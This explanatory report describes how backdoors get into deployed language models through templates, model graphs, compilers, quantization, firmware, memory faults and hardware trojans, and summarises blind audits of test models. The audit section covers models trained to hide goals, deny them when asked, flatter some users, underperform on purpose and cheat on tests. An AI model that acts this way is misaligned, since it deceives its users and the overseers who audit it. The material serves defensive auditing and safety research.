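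Fogel and colleagues are less optimistic. They point out that organisations often customise templates for good reasons, so a check that flags every difference would raise too many false alarms to be practical at scale. In one of their tests, putting safety instructions in both the template and the system prompt raised the rate at which models refused harmful requests by about 12 percentage points. This is a good argument against automatically rejecting every template that differs from the original, but a weaker one against reviewing the differences, since at most 3,130 templates in the whole collection can differ and the agency has only one to check.

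The template in the file isn't always the one that runs. Some inference programs use their own template formats, and llama.cpp's server lets the operator supply a separate template, so the auditor should also look at the finished text that reaches the model. An altered template can produce the same text as the original on ordinary requests, but if the agency logs the finished text, any instruction added when the trigger appears will be in the log.

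### Backdoors in the model graph

Someone can also plant a behaviour in the structure of a model's computation. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys backdoors that consist of an extra path through the model graph. The path has no effect on ordinary inputs but overrides the normal result when a trigger appears.

Because the path is part of the structure, retraining may not remove it. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which Langford and colleagues erased all of an image model's learned weights and retrained it on clean data. The architectural backdoor still worked on 96.2% of triggered inputs, while an ordinary backdoor in the weights worked on fewer than 2%. Removing the path is far more effective. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues cut out an added branch, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 2% and the model stayed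 just as accurate.

An auditor can look for such a path by exporting the graph as a list of operations and comparing it with the architecture the developer published. A program should do the comparison, because only 37% of professional reviewers in a study by Langford and colleagues noticed an added part. The comparison is quick, needs no training data and should reveal a separate branch or an unfamiliar operation. It often misses a backdoor spread across several layers, and it can't show anything that a compiler adds afterwards.

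How much this matters to a customer depends on the file format. ONNX and TensorFlow SavedModel files contain the graph, so anyone who repackages them could alter it. A GGUF file normally only names the architecture, and the inference program builds the graph from its own code. So for the agency, checking the graph mostly means checking its copy of llama.cpp.

Childress and colleagues report that the security company Protect AI has flagged suspected architectural backdoors in public ONNX and TensorFlow files. No public analysis has shown that a trigger can activate any of them. Küchler and colleagues found accidental faults in the graphs of 269 public ONNX models, where a misused operation could leak data between users whose requests the model processed together.

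### How compilation can change an answer

Compilers make models faster partly by merging operations. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example in which a compiler replaces

((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

with

0.1 × x + 0.2

In exact arithmetic the two expressions are equal. But computers round after each operation, so changing the steps can change the last digits of the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

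Chen and colleagues define three levels of agreement between an original model *M* and its compiled version *C*:

- **Identical scores:** *M*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) for every possible input *x*.
- **Identical decisions:** the highest-scoring answer is the same for every possible input, even if the scores differ slightly.
- **Identical decisions in testing:** the highest-scoring answer is the same for every input that somebody tried.

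They tested three widely used compilers on two kinds of hardware. None produced identical scores, though the differences were all smaller than a millionth. In each setting, the decisions matched on all 100 randomly chosen inputs. That establishes only the third level of agreement. A decision can still change on an untested input if the two best answers are so close that

highest score − second-highest score < change caused by compilation

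Chen and colleagues showed that someone can prepare a model so that a trigger works only after an official, unmodified compiler has processed the model. Compilation leaves the model's answers to ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

They also examined 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, in which they had planted nothing. For each model, they searched for images on which the top two answers were almost tied and checked whether compilation changed the answer. In 31 models, they found a pixel pattern that changed the answer at least 80% of the time, even when they filled the rest of the image at random.

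The survey shows that an ordinary compiler can change the answers of unaltered public models, but it does not show that 31% of popular models contain backdoors. The researchers had to compute the patterns deliberately, and a user would be very unlikely to produce one by chance. Because the survey used images, it provides little evidence about how often compilation changes the output of large language models. Those models choose many tokens in each answer, and one different choice can change everything that follows.

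In three image models with a planted trigger, fine-tuning reduced the trigger's success rate from about 100% to between 5% and 24%, which was still above the rate in clean models.

A compromised compiler could also add a backdoor, much as Thompson's C compiler did. The ImpNet paper describes an experiment in which a compiler inserted a hidden branch while translating a model. The branch was not in the original graph, so an auditor would have had to inspect the compiled version to find it.

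### Behaviour that appears after quantization

Quantization changes a model far more than compilation does. In its simplest form, it replaces each weight *w* with the nearest multiple of a step size *s*:

stored weight = *s* × round(*w* / *s*)

If *s* is 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models can therefore produce the same quantized model. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) proved in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two such models can behave differently. Their quantized version can't match both, so a good result at full precision doesn't guarantee a good result after quantization.

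An attacker can build a model that passes tests at full precision but misbehaves once quantized. *Mind the Gap* (Dardini and colleagues, 2025) and *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) both demonstrated this.

Comparing answers before and after quantization would have exposed several of these models. Dardini and colleagues tested two translation models with just over a billion parameters on fictional military messages in English. At full precision, neither model swapped the terms for friendly and enemy forces when translating into Ukrainian. After quantization, they swapped between 56% and 85% of these terms. A general measure of translation quality revealed much less, falling only from 33.4 to 31.3 out of 100 in the model with the most swaps.

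The comparison has to use the exact quantization method the customer will use. In a separate test, Dardini and colleagues prepared a translation model to misbehave in an 8-bit format, where it swapped 84% of the terms. It swapped 46% in one 4-bit format but only 5% in two others. An auditor who tested only one of those two would have seen little wrong.

Li and colleagues studied customers who take the main model from a trusted developer and a fine-tuning adapter from a stranger. One of their test adapters classified requests as safe or unsafe. At full precision, it wrongly labelled 7% of requests in a restricted category as safe. After the researchers quantized the main model, that figure rose to between 48% and 94% across five quantization methods, yet the adapter still scored at least 94% on ordinary test inputs.

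An overall score can hide this kind of failure, so Li and colleagues propose dividing the test inputs into groups. For each group *c*, the auditor calculates

*H*(*c*) = inputs with an acceptable answer before quantization but not after / all inputs in the group

The auditor rejects the system if *H*(*c*) exceeds a preset limit in any group. Improvements elsewhere don't offset new failures. For the restricted requests, *H*(*c*) would have been at least about 40% with every quantization method. The auditor doesn't need to know what the attacker wanted, but the test inputs must include the affected category.

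Suppose quantization makes the agency's assistant drop complaints from 70% of the letters that name a certain contractor, and 1% of all letters name it. A randomly chosen letter would then have a 0.7% chance of revealing the problem, and an auditor would need about 430 letters for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the auditor thought to test only letters naming the contractor, three would be enough.

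A poor result doesn't prove tampering, because quantization without tampering also changes a model's answers. Li and colleagues tested an unaltered adapter that classified the tone of financial texts, and its score fell from about 96% to 79% with two of the quantization methods. A drop that large would be a good reason not to deploy the adapter, whatever the cause.

### Files that run code when opened

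Many older PyTorch models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Loading the file runs these instructions, which can call almost any Python function, including ones that run commands on the computer. Recent versions of PyTorch block most such calls by default, but a user can turn the protection off.

The problem extends beyond pickle. Childress and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues showed that a TensorFlow SavedModel file can contain operations that run commands when software loads it, without affecting the model's predictions. Childress and colleagues recommend allowing only operations on an approved list and loading untrusted files in an isolated environment.

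Safetensors, a format Hugging Face developed as a safer alternative, contains a description of each block of weights followed by the numbers themselves. It has no place for instructions for the loader to carry out. GGUF also stores its contents as data, but that data includes the chat template, which the inference software later runs. Both formats remove the main way of hiding malware in a model file, although bugs in the loader could still be exploited.

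But a backdoor in the weights passes through either format unchanged. A safetensors model also comes with separate template, tokenizer and configuration files, which someone could alter. Some repositories include Python code for unusual architectures, which the loader runs if the user allows it. An auditor should read that code before allowing it to run.

### A sequence of checks

An auditor can work through these parts in the following order, which begins with the cheapest check.

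1. **Compare the template and configuration with the original.** The original should come from the developer's own repository. The comparison should include the tokenizer, any default system prompt and the sampler settings, and the auditor should find a reason for each difference. This would have exposed the altered templates in both template studies. It would not have exposed the backdoors that depended on quantization or compilation, because those were in the weights.

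2. **Compare the model graphs.** The auditor should do this after each conversion as well as on the original download. It would probably have revealed a single added branch like the one Bober-Irizar and colleagues removed, and comparing the compiled graph might have revealed ImpNet's. It could easily have missed a backdoor spread across many layers.

3. **Run the same inputs before and after each conversion and compilation.** Setting the sampler to choose the most probable token each time prevents random choices from causing differences. The inputs should cover every category in which an error would be serious. This would have exposed the swapped friend and enemy terms and the failures on restricted requests. It would almost certainly have missed the backdoor in the compiler study, because the answers matched unless the trigger was present. It would also have missed an altered template if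 both runs used the same one.

4. **Rebuild the software from source.** If the supplier's build process always gives the same bytes, the auditor can compile the published code and compare the result with the supplied program. This can reveal a change that someone made to the program after the developers published its source. It would not have caught the altered templates, the quantization backdoors or the behaviour in the compiler study, which used official compilers. It might have caught a compromised compiler like ImpNet's, provided that the auditor's own tools were clean.

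5. **Test the exact package that will be deployed.** This means the final quantized file with the same adapter, template, system prompt, compiler, type of chip and sampler settings that users will get. Such a test would have exposed the quantization backdoors even if the auditor had no full-precision version to compare, as long as it included the affected categories. It would have missed the template and compiler backdoors unless the inputs happened to contain the trigger. Some white-box methods are also harder to use at this stage, because compiled models often lack the functions that those methods need.

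The auditor should record a hash of every file in the tested package, along with the software versions and settings. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the before-and-after comparison whenever the deployment configuration changes. The agency would therefore repeat it after switching from one 4-bit format to another, even if the new file came from the same volunteer and the same original weights.

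## Experiments on accelerator firmware and chips

The agency can hash every file in its package and test the package on its own machine. But in service, the assistant runs on a rented server whose firmware and chips the agency never sees. Someone who altered the firmware or chips could change the assistant's summaries without changing any file's hash.

### What runs beneath the inference code

The **driver** connects the inference code to the accelerator. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's driver software has two main parts. One is a library with few privileges, which ordinary programs use. The other runs inside the operating system's kernel, where it allocates GPU memory and stops programs from accessing each other's data. Anyone who controls the kernel part can read or change whatever is on the GPU, including the weights.

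The **accelerator firmware** runs on the GPU's small management processor. The **board management controller** is a separate small computer on the server's main board. Administrators use it to restart the server or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main processor is off. An intruder who controlled it could replace the software that runs the model, even though the controller does none of the model's computation itself.

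The layers below the firmware are the **memory**, which holds the running copy of the weights, and the **circuits**, which do the calculations. A GPU's circuits can't be changed after manufacture, but the owner of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) can rewire it by loading a new configuration file.

| Layer | Can it change after purchase? | Who normally signs the change |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Yes, through software updates | The accelerator maker, the operating-system distributor or the server's owner |
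| Accelerator firmware | Usually | The accelerator maker, although some devices don't check |
| Board management controller | Yes | The server manufacturer |
| Memory | Its contents change constantly | Nobody |
| Circuits | Not in a GPU; yes in an FPGA | For an FPGA, whoever built the configuration, if the owner has switched signature checks on |

### From secure boot to remote attestation

**Secure boot** stops a device from running firmware that its maker has not approved. The device starts with code in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. This code hashes the next piece of firmware and checks the maker's signature, using a public key built into the chip. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the piece after it in the same way. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start up this way.

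**Measured boot** records what ran instead of blocking it. Before each piece of firmware starts, the piece before it takes a hash, known as a measurement, and adds it to a protected register:

new register value = hash(old register value, measurement)

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every component and the order in which they started. Altered firmware can't erase its own measurement, because earlier code recorded that measurement before the altered firmware ran.

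**Remote attestation** lets someone in another place check that record:

1. The verifier, here the agency, sends the device a fresh random number.
2. The device signs the random number and its measurements with a private key that should never leave the chip.
3. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the device's key back to the manufacturer. It also checks that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of them.
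4. The verifier confirms that the report contains the random number it sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of approved versions.

NVIDIA certifies the device keys for its data-centre GPUs and publishes the reference values for the driver and GPU firmware in signed files. A customer who accepts a passing attestation result is therefore trusting NVIDIA about both the chip's identity and the firmware's contents. The GPU's report does not cover the rest of the server, so the main processor and the board management controller need separate attestations, with reference values from their own manufacturers.

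### Firmware checks on a Mali GPU

Arm designs Mali GPUs mainly for phones and other small devices. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that the operating system loads firmware for the GPU's small control processor from an ordinary file, without any signature check. Another team's attack, MOLE, replaced that firmware and could then steal protected data or change AI results, though the attacker first needed control of the operating system's kernel.

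Hasan's proposal, FAARM, moves the check into the secure monitor, which is the most privileged software on an Arm processor and runs separately from the operating system.

1. The vendor signs a package that contains the firmware and a manifest listing its version number and hash. The signing key stays offline.
2. The driver passes the package to the secure monitor. FAARM assumes that the driver may already be compromised.
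3. The monitor hashes the firmware and checks the signature with a public key stored on the device.
4. The monitor compares the version number with the last one it accepted.
5. The monitor writes the firmware into the control processor's memory, locks that memory and stores the new version number.

If someone tampers with the firmware before verification, its hash changes and no longer matches the vendor's signature. An attacker without the signing key can't produce a valid new signature. The vendor's signed hash serves as the reference value, so the device doesn't need its own list of every good version.

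A valid signature doesn't help if someone changes the firmware after the monitor checks it but before it runs. To prevent this, FAARM verifies, loads and locks the firmware in one uninterrupted sequence. An auditor should check where the file is held during that sequence. If the monitor hashes a copy in memory that the driver can still write to, someone could alter the copy before the monitor loads it. The monitor should first move the file into protected memory, then hash and load that copy.

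**Rollback** means installing an old version that the vendor really did sign but that has a known flaw. The signature is genuine, so only the version check can stop it. FAARM accepts a package only if

new version number > last accepted version number

Taken literally, this rule would also reject the current firmware at the next startup, because its number would equal the stored one. A working product would have to accept an equal number and refuse only lower ones. It would also need to store the number where an attacker couldn't reset it.

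In Hasan's tests, FAARM blocked all 50 attempts to load tampered firmware and all 50 attempted rollbacks, and it accepted every valid package. Checking and locking took about 1.6 milliseconds. Hasan ran the tests in Google Colab, an online programming service, simulating the GPU in software and using an ordinary file in place of the protected version counter. The results support the logic of the checks, but FAARM has never run on a Mali chip. Hasan leaves remote attestation for later work, so a finished version would initially protect the device without giving remote customers a way to verify that protection.

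### What a passed attestation leaves open

A device will pass attestation even if the maker's approved firmware contains a planted function, so attestation alone can't settle disputes such as the one over alleged backdoors in NVIDIA's chips. An attestation report also describes the device at the moment of measurement, usually start-up, and may not show later changes to memory.

The evidence is reliable only if the signing keys stay secret. SecurityWeek reports on an attack by researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology that can extract cryptographic keys from the protected environments on Intel and AMD processors. It can also extract attestation keys, which an attacker could use to run AI workloads without NVIDIA's protection. The attack requires physical access to the server, but the equipment cost less than $1,000. Intel (2025) responded that it considers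 physical attacks of this type outside the scope of its technology's protections.

That leaves the agency with good evidence that no remote intruder has tampered with the server, but weaker evidence that the people who house it haven't. If the agency suspects the cloud company, it also has to find out who can enter the building and open the machines.

### Independent firmware review

A firmware review can find a harmful function in firmware that would pass attestation. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, runs a review programme called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). Approved security firms examine a manufacturer's firmware, including its source code, and publish a short report with a hash of the version they reviewed.

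The hash lets a customer match the review to a particular machine. The agency could take the firmware measurement from an attestation report and look for a review of the same version. When the manufacturer updates the firmware, the measurement changes and the old review no longer covers the running version, so someone has to review at least the changes.

A source code review can find nothing wrong even when the firmware contains a hidden behaviour. The reviewers may overlook a short, innocent-looking condition, or the installed firmware may not match the source code they read. Thompson exploited this kind of mismatch with the C compiler. Reviewers can reduce the risk of a mismatch by building the firmware themselves and comparing the result with the manufacturer's file.

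Caliptra extends this openness to part of the chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed it as a design for the small block that begins the chain of start-up checks and signs attestation reports. The circuit descriptions and firmware are public, so customers don't have to rely on a reviewer the manufacturer chose. They must still trust that the factory built the published circuit, and the rest of an accelerator usually remains secret.

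### Memory faults that change the weights

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. A program that accesses some rows of memory rapidly enough can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data that it has no permission to write, including another user's model weights.

The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. In a common 16-bit format for weights, one bit gives the sign, five give the exponent (the power of two) and ten give the fraction. If a weight is 0.5, flipping its lowest fraction bit changes it to about 0.5005, which would rarely matter. Flipping its highest exponent bit makes it 32,768, and a single weight of that size can outweigh everything else in its layer.

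In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such faults on a discrete NVIDIA graphics card, the RTX A6000. They found only eight flipped bits in the four memory banks they tested, but a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. Ordinary tests would reveal a drop that large, so by itself it makes a poor hidden behaviour.

Planting a backdoor takes more control. Tol, Islam and colleagues planted one in an image classifier on real hardware in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021). Later results were hard to reproduce on other machines because each memory chip has its own pattern of weak cells. Roy, Wang and colleagues took those patterns into account in *ROBBIN* (2026). On three ordinary DDR4 memory chips, the trigger worked close to 90% of the time, and the altered classifiers kept at least 83% accuracy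 on normal images.

Those classifiers sort tiny pictures into ten categories, and the memory was in ordinary computers. The attacker also had to run software on the victim's machine, know the model's weights and map the machine's weak memory cells beforehand. The experiment shows that memory faults can plant a trigger, but it does not show that they could make a large language model drop complaints about one contractor.

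Hashing the downloaded file would miss such a change, because the file on disk stays the same. An auditor can instead hash the weights in memory at unpredictable times and compare the result with a hash taken just after a clean load. That reference hash has to come from memory too, since inference software often rearranges weights as it loads them. Hashing only the weights would miss changes to code in GPU memory, so the check should also cover that code. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues altered a maths library's code there without changing the weights, which cut some models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero.

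### What error correction still offers

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits alongside the data. NVIDIA's workstation cards probably store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit in the block and to detect two. If three or more bits flip, the memory may make a wrong correction and report nothing.

NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence, and it stopped the GPU attacks published before mid-2026. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that ECC no longer reliably protects these cards. In *GPUHammer*, the A6000 had produced about 16 flipped bits per gigabyte, and 14 months later the same model produced about 114,000.

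ECC is still worth switching on because it can reveal an attack. Lin and colleagues counted 387 double faults and two triple faults across four models of card with ECC off. ECC would have detected the double faults, though it couldn't have corrected them. On an A6000 with ECC on, their attack caused a detected but uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The card also counts the single-bit errors it corrects, and an ordinary user can read that count. A sudden rise could mean an attack or a failing memory chip, and the agency would want to know about either.

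Many customers don't have ECC protection. It can slow work on these cards by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of the memory, and *GPUBreach* found two cloud companies that left it off by default. *GPUThor* used cards rented from a provider that offered no way to turn it on.

All these GPU experiments used workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. The largest data-centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead, and *GPUBreach* reported in May 2026 that nobody had demonstrated such an attack on server GPUs with HBM. This is only partly reassuring, because laboratory tests have flipped bits in an older generation of HBM, and an NVIDIA notice lists the company's Hopper and Blackwell generations among those that may be affected. The research-computing consortium OSG (2026) has directed its members to NVIDIA's newer guidance, Security Notice 5873, which followed *GPUThor*. The agency can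 lower its risk by paying for sole use of a GPU, because an outsider must run a program on the same card to attack it this way.

### Monitoring a model for altered weights

Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, propose a monitor that looks for the effects of flipped bits while a model runs:

1. Before deployment, the monitor records statistics on each layer's activations in the clean model, such as the share that are close to zero.
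2. During use, small counters in the accelerator collect the same statistics.
3. A trained classifier decides whether the pattern suggests altered weights.
4. If it does, the monitor works out which layers have shifted most.
5. In those layers, the monitor replaces any weight far outside the normal range with the layer's average.

The fourth step uses a simple score. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is the average, over all the statistics for a layer, of

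|current value − clean value| / |clean value|

If the share of a layer's activations that are close to zero falls from its normal 60% to 45%, that statistic contributes 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, to the layer's score. The monitor flags a layer when the rise in its score is more than two standard deviations above the average rise across layers.

The monitor worked well on image models. It detected up to 98% of attacks and raised one classifier's accuracy from 0.1% to 67.4%, compared with 69.8% before the attack. Results on language models were weaker. Detection ranged from 74% to 95%, and repair raised the score of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, from 22% to only 27%, compared with 67.3% before the attack. Replacing a weight with an average removes an extreme value but doesn't restore the right one. A customer with a verified copy of the weights can reload it, so the detector would be the useful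 part for the agency.

Detection also depends on which bits flip. The monitor caught 95–98% of changes to exponent bits, but only 70–75% of changes to fraction bits, with false alarms in 10–15% of cases. Tests on one to eight random flips gave better results, but still had false-alarm rates of about 3–4%. If a 4% rate applied to every request, a system that summarises 100,000 letters a day would raise 4,000 false alarms. Staff would soon ignore them unless the monitor raised an alarm only when it detected a pattern across many requests.

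Rahaman and colleagues mostly tested faults that badly damage accuracy, so their results don't show whether the monitor would detect a backdoor that doesn't change ordinary answers. They measured detection in software on a GPU and separately estimated that the hardware would add under 4% to chip area and about 10% to delay. Nobody has manufactured an accelerator with the monitor built in. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that compromised firmware or a malicious circuit in the same chip could defeat it.

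### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is an unwanted circuit that someone adds while designing or manufacturing a chip. Smith and Ingram (2025) warn in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that trojans in accelerators could corrupt a model, insert a backdoor or leak information. Most experiments so far have been on small, specialised chips.

Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, showed that someone can split a hidden behaviour between a model's weights and the chip that runs it, so that a scan of the weights alone finds nothing. They studied image classifiers on custom accelerators for small devices and excluded commercial GPUs. They argue that circuit tests would miss such a small addition to the chip, but they did not run those tests.

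*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) showed that a circuit generated by a compromised tool can behave differently from the model it came from, even if the model file never changes. The experiments used two small image classifiers on a hobbyist-scale FPGA board. The tool's own verification tries one input at a time and resets the design before each check, so it can't detect behaviour that develops over a long session.

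Separate approvals of the model and the chip would have missed both behaviours. The auditor therefore has to test the final package on the type of device that will be used, with its final firmware. The test should include long runs without a restart, because a device can behave well for its first hundred answers and then change.

The auditor should also compare individual answers instead of overall scores. In the mildest *FINN-Tro* configuration, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With a test set of 1,000 images and accuracy near 93%, chance alone gives a standard error of

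√(0.93 × 0.07 / 1,000) ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points

so a drop of that size on a fresh set of images would mean very little. If the auditor runs the same 1,000 images through the original model and the device, every disagreement shows up. These networks were so heavily quantized that harmless rounding should cause few or none. A large language model on a GPU is harder to compare, because honest rounding differences can change its answers.

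Neither comparison will expose a trigger that the test inputs don't contain. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* quotes Swarup Bhunia, who worked on both *HAMLOCK* and *BARE-AI*, recommending checks on the manufactured silicon together with monitoring during use. Monitoring is more convincing when it runs on separate hardware from another supplier, because a suspect company that also makes the monitor could disable it with the same trojan. Bhunia expects the *HAMLOCK* approach to work for language models on specialised chips, and the team is working on this, but its published results cover only image classifiers.

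### Inspecting the circuits

Chip designers can look for unwanted circuits before manufacture. They simulate the design, write rules it must always obey, and use mathematical tools to search for states that break those rules. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) describes this work as still labour-intensive. Its AI-assisted case study concentrates on one control module of an open NVIDIA accelerator design. These methods need the design files, which makers of commercial GPUs don't normally give to customers, and the methods can't detect anything the factory adds later.

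Tests on finished chips cover that later stage. Logic testing feeds in many inputs and checks the outputs, so it misses rare triggers for the same reason random prompts do. Side-channel analysis compares a chip's power use or timing with that of a trusted chip. The additions in *HAMLOCK* increased chip area by at most about 0.1%, and two of the three chip designs showed similarly small changes in power use. Two unmodified chips from the same factory can differ by more than that.

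Chip imaging is the most direct check. A laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope and compares the pictures with the intended layout. This can reveal an added circuit that has never been active, so the laboratory doesn't have to know the trigger. Imaging requires specialist equipment, a trustworthy layout and, for a chip with billions of transistors, extensive analysis. It would miss a trojan that was already in the design, because the pictures would match the layout.

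Imaging of this kind also destroys the chip, so a customer can inspect only a sample. If someone altered every chip in a production run, examining one could be enough. If someone altered 1% of them, the laboratory would have to take apart about 300 (3/*p* again) for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. At an assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator, that would destroy $9 million of hardware, not counting the laboratory's time. If someone altered only the boards on their way to one customer, a sample from the factory would include none of them.

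Large cloud companies and governments might pay for such inspections, but the agency can't afford them and doesn't own the chips. It can still ask the cloud company for attestation reports and firmware reviews, insist on ECC, and recompute a sample of its summaries on hardware from a different maker.

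## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

Microsoft's researchers knew what kind of backdoor their test models contained and had built their trigger scanner to look for it. A blind audit is closer to the agency's position because one team plants a behaviour in a model and another investigates without knowing what the behaviour is.

A blind audit is harder than running a detector, which only has to score each model for one kind of backdoor. A blind auditor has to think of possible behaviours, devise a test for each, and decide when the evidence is good enough. If a model has been trained to omit complaints from its summaries, an auditor could easily mistake an omission for an ordinary error.

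### The 2025 auditing game

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automated judges that score a model's answers during training. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only send queries, did not.

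The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders to look for revealing features in the model's activations. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions.

The result fits the argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, but it is weak evidence for it. Only one team lacked the weights, and it might have failed for other reasons. That team also lacked the training data, so the game can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

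A second game supports the same conclusion. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes automated auditors, which researchers can run as often as they like. Anthropic ran them on the model from the 2025 game, but a result on one model is little evidence of how well an auditing method works in general.

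### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations that demonstrate it, and in others with invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. There is one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method. Anthropic reports that after the stronger concealment training, the models confessed less than 2% of the time.

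The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, or 896 per tool.

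Three of the tools change how the investigator samples from the target. With text completion, the target continues raw text without chat markers. With user-turn sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With prefilling, the investigator supplies the first words of the target's answer. Each tool also has a batch version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and returns all the outputs at once.

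| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, batch version | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling, batch version | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, batch version | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without batches | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
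| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tool found the behaviour more than half the time on average, but results varied widely with how the behaviour had been trained. On models that had learned it from documents, batch text completion succeeded in more than 80% of attempts, partly because those models learned from plain text and tend to reproduce it. On models that had learned from example conversations, the gains were modest, and with the stronger concealment training they largely disappeared. In that hardest group, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

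In one of the behaviours, the model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. This resembles the invented backdoor that drops complaints about a contractor. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the behaviour, and none of the white-box tools helped. Batch user-turn sampling, which makes the target write users' messages, found it in 15 of 16 attempts on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the weaker concealment training. The target invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew where to look. The same method might make the agency's model produce letters that name the contractor.

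### Why good tools often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator, by checking whether their outputs contained useful evidence. Several tools that did well on this test did not improve the audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

In two thirds of the runs that offered the ordinary text-completion tool, the investigator never called it. When it could prefill the target's responses, it often supplied words that the target would probably have said anyway. The batch versions worked better because the helper model did this part of the job.

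Other tools distracted the investigator. Petri invents scenarios, plays them out with the target and grades the conversations. After reading Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the target only about a third as often as it otherwise did. It identified one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. Honesty steering hurt the investigator's results more, because the steered models often claimed to have faults they didn't have.

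In other cases the investigator had good evidence and misread it. One model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator took it for flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the investigator then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

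These failures are partly due to the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even by 2025 standards. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as investigators improve. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the whole benchmark with a stronger investigator, so 58% may well understate what a current model could do with the same tools.

### Audits with stronger investigators

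Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used a somewhat stronger auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on some of the AuditBench models. To make the models easier to question, they also trained a fresh copy of Llama on a test model's answers to everyday requests. The copy picked up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. Removing every answer that openly showed the behaviour made little difference, so the effect resembles subliminal learning.

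When the researchers pressed the models to disclose a hidden goal, the originals did so in about 22% of answers and the copies in about 65%. The auditor then read three answers at a time, without a list of possible behaviours, and identified at least the general topic of the planted behaviour in 78% of trials with the copies and 38% with the originals. Using a copy helped much less when it came from a different base model or when the original had received the stronger concealment training. An auditor would therefore need the original's base model, which the agency could probably get if the original were a fine-tuned open-weight model.

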